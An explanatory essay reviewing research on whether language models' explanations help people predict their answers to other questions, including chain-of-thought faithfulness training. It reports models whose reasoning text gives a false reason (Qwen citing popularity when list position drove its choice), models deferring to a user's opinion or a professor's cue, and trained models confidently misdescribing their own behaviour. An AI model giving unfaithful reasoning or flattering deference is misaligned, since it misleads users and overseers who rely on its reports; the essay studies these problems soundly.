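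Pal and colleagues also kept the problem the same. Their result concerns how far a text's influence extends to other models, so it leaves open whether the text would help anyone predict the first model's answer to a new problem, such as a question about a different patient.

Someone predicting a model's answer also has to keep it separate from their own. Suppose the model doesn't square the height and divides 80 by 2. A doctor who reads this can predict that the model will answer 40 while knowing that the correct answer is 20. If she also realises that the model often skips this step, she can predict its mistake for the next patient. Pal and colleagues' experiment would have counted a second model as disagreeing with the first if it corrected the mistake and answered 20, and as agreeing if it carried on to 40, whether or not it could have predicted the first model's answer for the next patient.

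## What would an explanation need in order to carry over?

An explanation of one answer can help someone predict another if four conditions hold:

- The explanation states a rule and the rule's limits, as well as the reasons for one answer.
- The model follows the rule in other cases.
- The reader can apply the rule.
- The rule covers the new case.

No single study established this list, but each condition accounts for some of the failures in the earlier experiments.

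### Stating a rule and its limits

*Would this change your answer?* contains an example of an explanation with both a rule and its limits. Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that included the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1 and then adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

"Gemma misread the function" would explain this mistake but wouldn't help predict the next one. To find a rule, the researchers had another language model edit the prompt and run Gemma repeatedly on each version. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when the names were "a" and "b". Gemma seems to make this mistake when the names suggest an upper and a lower bound.

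Other edits showed how widely the rule applies. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake about 57 percent of the time. Replacing only one of the two original names removed most of the mistakes, and deleting the surrounding code made almost no difference. Someone who knew this could make a good guess about what Gemma would do with a similar function with different names.

The same study shows what can happen when an explanation has no rule. The researchers gave language models three tools that describe a task model's internal activity, then asked them whether a particular edit would change the task model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. The researchers also checked the output of one tool, which describes the activity in sentences, for 479 edits that did change the behaviour. For only 3 of those edits did the sentences state that the edited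 feature caused the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the language models had to guess whether they were connected.

### Following the rule in other cases

An explanation can state a clear rule that the model doesn't follow. In another example from this study, Qwen3 8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. A reader who believed the reasoning text would have expected the show's position to make no difference. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures failed in the same way when the men and women in the driving dilemma swapped places.

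Mills and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing their task model with a formula whose outputs were certain to follow the rule in their explanation. With a real language model, the explanation alone doesn't show whether the model follows the rule, so someone has to check by running the model on other cases.

### Applying the rule to the right cases

A correct rule can still be useless to the reader, like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' eight-feature formula for apartment prices. A vague rule, such as that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", leaves the conditions unspecified, so the reader can't check whether the changed question meets them.

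The rule also has to cover the new case, and the reader has to recognise whether it does. A reader can use "all birds can fly" to predict what the model will say about penguins, but can't use "eagles have strong wings" that way. Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of questions an explanation covered and the accuracy of its predictions. So although a model seems likely to break broad rules more often than narrow ones, the loss of accuracy may be smaller than one might fear.

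### How much would such an explanation add?

Suppose a reader can predict a model's yes-or-no answers without help, and is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of case. The reader then sees an explanation that states a rule covering 40 percent of new cases. On those cases, the reader applies the rule correctly 90 percent of the time, the model follows it 85 percent of the time, and the reader's errors are unrelated to the model's departures from the rule.

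The rule covers 400 of 1,000 new cases. The reader applies it correctly to 360 of these and predicts the model's answer in the 306 where the model follows the rule. In the other 40 covered cases, the reader misapplies the rule and predicts the opposite answer, which happens to be right in the 6 cases where the model also departs from the rule. The reader is therefore right in 312 of the 400 covered cases, or 78 percent. They are still right in 420 of the 600 cases that the rule doesn't cover, which makes 732 correct predictions in total. The explanation has raised their overall accuracy from 70 to 73.2 percent.

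In general, let *c* be the share of cases that the rule covers, *r* the share of those in which the reader applies it correctly, *m* the share in which the model follows it, and *b* the reader's accuracy without help:

accuracy on covered cases = *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*)

gain = *c* × (accuracy on covered cases − *b*)

The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes and the others stay the same.

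| Change to the example | Accuracy on covered cases | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 3.2 |
| The reader always applies the rule correctly | 85% | 6.0 |
| The model always follows the rule | 90% | 8.0 |
| The rule covers 80% of cases | 78% | 6.4 |
| The model follows the rule 75% of the time | 70% | 0 |
| The predictor is right 80% of the time without help | 78% | −0.8 |

An explanation can meet all four conditions fairly well and still add little. A gain of 3.2 points is a normalised gain of about 11 percent, and a study the size of Hase and Bansal's would be too small to distinguish it from zero. When the model follows the rule 75 percent of the time, the explanation doesn't help this reader, even though the rule correctly describes most of the model's answers.

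If the explanation also described every case in which the model breaks the rule, the longer rule would always hold. The gain would then rise to 8 points if the reader could apply the longer rule as well as the short one. But if the extra detail lowered the reader's success from 90 to 75 percent, the gain would be only 2 points, and the shorter explanation would be better.

The example also assumes that the reader finds all cases equally hard. In practice, a rule helps most where the model's answers would otherwise surprise the reader. The same explanation would add 11.2 points if the reader were right on only half of the covered cases without help, but nothing if they were already right on 78 percent. An explanation may therefore be true and clear but not improve predictions, because it only repeats what anyone would expect of a sensible model.

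### How people learn rules with exceptions

In the calculation, the reader receives a rule and applies it. But people who read about a model's answer also try to make sense of it themselves, and psychologists have studied how this affects what they learn.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people eight drawings of robots from two made-up categories, "glorps" and "drents". Body shape was an obvious clue but was right for only six of the eight. A rule about the feet was harder to notice but worked for all eight. Every robot had differently shaped feet, but all the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones.

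Half of the participants wrote down why each robot might belong to its category, and the other half described each robot. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. The explainers also classified robots with foot shapes they had never seen more accurately. The describers had mentioned the feet more often, so paying attention to the right feature was not enough to find the rule.

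However, the people who described the robots were better at recognising most of the original ones. Explaining seems to make people look for a pattern that fits many cases, and sometimes overlook the details of each one. This helps prediction when the pattern always holds, but it can do harm when there are exceptions.

Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with descriptions of ten vehicles. For some participants, all the vehicles in one category suited cold climates and all those in the other suited warm ones. For others, two vehicles broke this pattern, and the two exceptions changed on each pass through the set. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so participants could always get a perfect score by memorising each colour's category.

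Participants classified the ten vehicles up to 15 times each and were told the correct answer every time. When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of the people who explained the answers never classified all ten correctly in one round, compared with 25 percent of those who just said aloud what they were thinking. The people who explained had learned more about climate and less about the colours.

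A second experiment found the same problem when people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted most of the answers. People who explained each individual's behaviour made more mistakes on the exceptions than people who only expected to explain it later. They still made more in the last of the five rounds, after seeing the right answers several times.

Something similar could happen to a person trying to understand an AI model. Suppose they conclude that a model agrees with whatever opinion the user states, when it does so only on moral questions. They may keep expecting it to agree on physics questions, even after seeing it disagree. In the worked example, suppose the reader also applies the rule to 200 of the 600 cases it doesn't cover, where it is no better than a coin toss. They get 100 of these right instead of 140, so their total falls from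 732 to 692, which is worse than if they had never read the explanation.

In a separate study of explaining, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found that people also use what they already know to judge how widely a pattern applies. Doing so could mislead someone predicting what a language model will do. A person who explains a difficult proof correctly can almost certainly do simple sums, but Vafa and colleagues found that people were often wrong when they expected this kind of consistency from language models.

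These experiments can't show what happens when people read an explanation, because the participants produced their own. Readers who are given the rule and its exceptions may not overgeneralise in the same way. Williams and colleagues expect that asking people to explain would make little difference if good teaching had already shown them the general pattern.

Still, a reader might learn more from being asked why a model broke its usual rule than from a list of the cases in which it did. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo had people spend extra time on two of the eight robots, which either both fitted the body-shape clue or both broke it. All eight robots stayed visible. Studying the exceptions did not help people who only thought aloud, as 8 of 60 found the rule about feet in each case. Among people who explained, 22 of 60 found it when the two robots fitted the clue and 26 of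 60 when they broke it.

### Training a model to write explanations that predict

If most explanations don't meet these conditions, researchers could try training models to write ones that do. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that lets another language model predict their answers to changed questions.

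The method has five steps. The researchers carry out the first step once, then repeat the other four in each round of training:

1. The researchers make pairs of questions, an original and a changed version, each with two possible answers.
2. The task model answers both and writes a reasoning text for each.
3. A second language model, the predictor, reads the original question, the reasoning text and the answer, then predicts the answer to the changed question. It also predicts without the reasoning text.
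4. If the prediction based on the text is wrong, an untrained copy of the task model rewrites the text, with up to ten attempts, until the predictor gets the answer right.
5. The researchers train the task model to write more texts like those that led to correct predictions and fewer like those that led to wrong ones.

Let *p*₊ be the probability that the task model gives to a text that led to a correct prediction, and *p*₋ the probability it gives to one that led to a wrong prediction. Leaving out a tiny constant, the training reduces this quantity:

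loss = −*R* × log(*p*₊) − 0.4 × *R* × log(1 − *p*₋)

The loss falls as *p*₊ rises and *p*₋ falls. The weight *R* is larger for texts that determined whether a prediction was right or wrong, so a text that corrected a mistake counts more than one from which the predictor learned nothing.

In the main experiments, the original question contained a cue, and the changed version was the same question without it. A typical cue was a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 35 percent of questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. To predict the answer without the cue, the predictor had to work out whether the cue had changed the model's answer.

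A predictor could be right about 65 percent of the time by always assuming that the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore used a score that gives such a predictor zero:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

Training raised this score by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12 percent of the influenced answers before training and 87 percent after, while wrongly blaming the cue in less than 3 percent of the other cases. Describing the test to a model in the prompt helped much less. For Qwen3-235B, it raised the score by about 11 points, compared with about 36 from training.

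In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving for the morning. The user adds that they think the answer is no, and the model answers no. Before training, the model's reasoning text contained only moral arguments, such as that eating the donut was minor. After training, the model first argued in its reasoning that eating it was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's opinion. From this second text, a reader can tell that the model would have answered yes without that opinion. The training did not stop the model from deferring to the user, and Hase and Potts did not intend it to.

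### What carried over, and what did not

The training carried over well to similar situations. Models also got better at revealing the influence of cues that were not in the training data, and a smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions.

This doesn't show that an explanation of one answer helps anyone predict the answer to a different question. The changed question was always the original without the cue, and the trained texts often stated its answer. In an example about arson, the model wrote that it would answer A but would defer to the professor and choose B, so the predictor only had to repeat A. This explanation helps someone check whether a cue influenced an answer, but it doesn't state when the model defers to professors. Since the cues changed only a minority of the answers, a reader who concluded that the model always defers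 would often be wrong about the next question.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, which better test whether the explanations contain a rule. A language model wrote related questions, for example by asking about different things or by changing "most" to "least". The researchers kept questions on which the predictor would have given a different answer from the task model, so that the predictor couldn't succeed just by solving the problem itself.

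Accuracy rose by only about 2 points. After training, the predictor's advantage from reading the reasoning text, rather than seeing only the answer, grew on two of the four sets of questions, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. On the remaining two sets, predictions improved about as much without the text, so training had made the model's answers easier to predict without making its reasoning more informative. On MMLU, there was no improvement.

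One of the successes shows what a more useful reason looks like. The model had to say whether "a man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that he is hiking. It answered no, and before training it explained that he might be on a street. The changed question put him on a mountain trail. The predictor expected the answer to change, since he was no longer on a street, but the model still answered no. After training, the model explained that the man could be standing still, which also applies to a man on a trail, and the predictor got the answer right.

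The general questions may have been harder because the model couldn't know which details would change. Hase and Potts tested this by leaving the cue out of the original question and adding it to the changed one. The model had to describe how it would react to a cue it had not seen, so it could only guess which of the six cues to discuss. A text about a hidden comment in the question might state a correct rule that is easy to apply, but it didn't help when the added cue was a professor's opinion, because the rule didn't cover that case.

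Covering more cases would not solve every problem. The researchers also trained Qwen3-235B directly on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly, but the score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer. The two kinds of cue changed the model's answers about equally often, so the difference is not due to one kind having much less influence. Hase and Potts suspect that the model has trouble with negation. Training on cues did not help with the general questions, and training on the general questions did not help with cues.

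### Explanations that helped weak predictors and misled strong ones

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, trained models on explanations much more like the description of Gemma's mistake. Each one listed the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported them, and other possible causes that the edits ruled out. The behaviours came mostly from real conversations with users. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on about 22,000 of these explanations and Qwen3.5 397B on about 34,000.

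In the study's prediction test, the weakest of the five predictors were more accurate with the trained models' explanations than without them, but the strongest were less accurate. According to the study, the trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects but were often wrong. They had learned what a good explanation looks like better than what causes their own behaviour.

A simpler test shows this. After the user gave an opinion, the models judged whether someone in a story had behaved badly and explained their judgement. The table shows how often they cited the user's opinion as a reason.

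| Model | When the opinion had changed the answer | When it had made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to the user's opinion almost every time, whether or not the opinion had influenced them, so its explanations were no more informative than before. The larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent.

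The worked example suggests why the same explanation can help one predictor and mislead another. A rule that is right in 78 percent of the cases it covers helps someone who would otherwise be right in 70 percent of them, but hurts someone who would be right in 80 percent. A strong predictor could avoid the loss by ignoring the explanation whenever its own judgement was better, but it would need a way to identify those cases, and an explanation can be confident and detailed even when it is wrong.

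Explanations might or might not help people, since all the predictors in both training studies were language models. A mistaken explanation may hurt the predictions of someone who knows the subject well more than those of a beginner. The result also depends on the test. The strongest predictors already did well from the conversation alone, so an explanation had to be very accurate to improve their predictions.

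The same study had more success with a narrower task, in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change their behaviour, rather than to write an explanation. What they learned carried over to new conversations, prompts from a different source and questions with cues. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. A different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the improvement probably did not come from the models having special access to their own workings.

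In the yes-or-no task, the person asking chooses the case, so the model doesn't have to predict which change the reader will care about or state a rule that someone else can apply. But a person who can already describe the changed case and has access to the model can usually run the model on it. An explanation is most useful for cases nobody has thought to ask about, and training has helped least with those.
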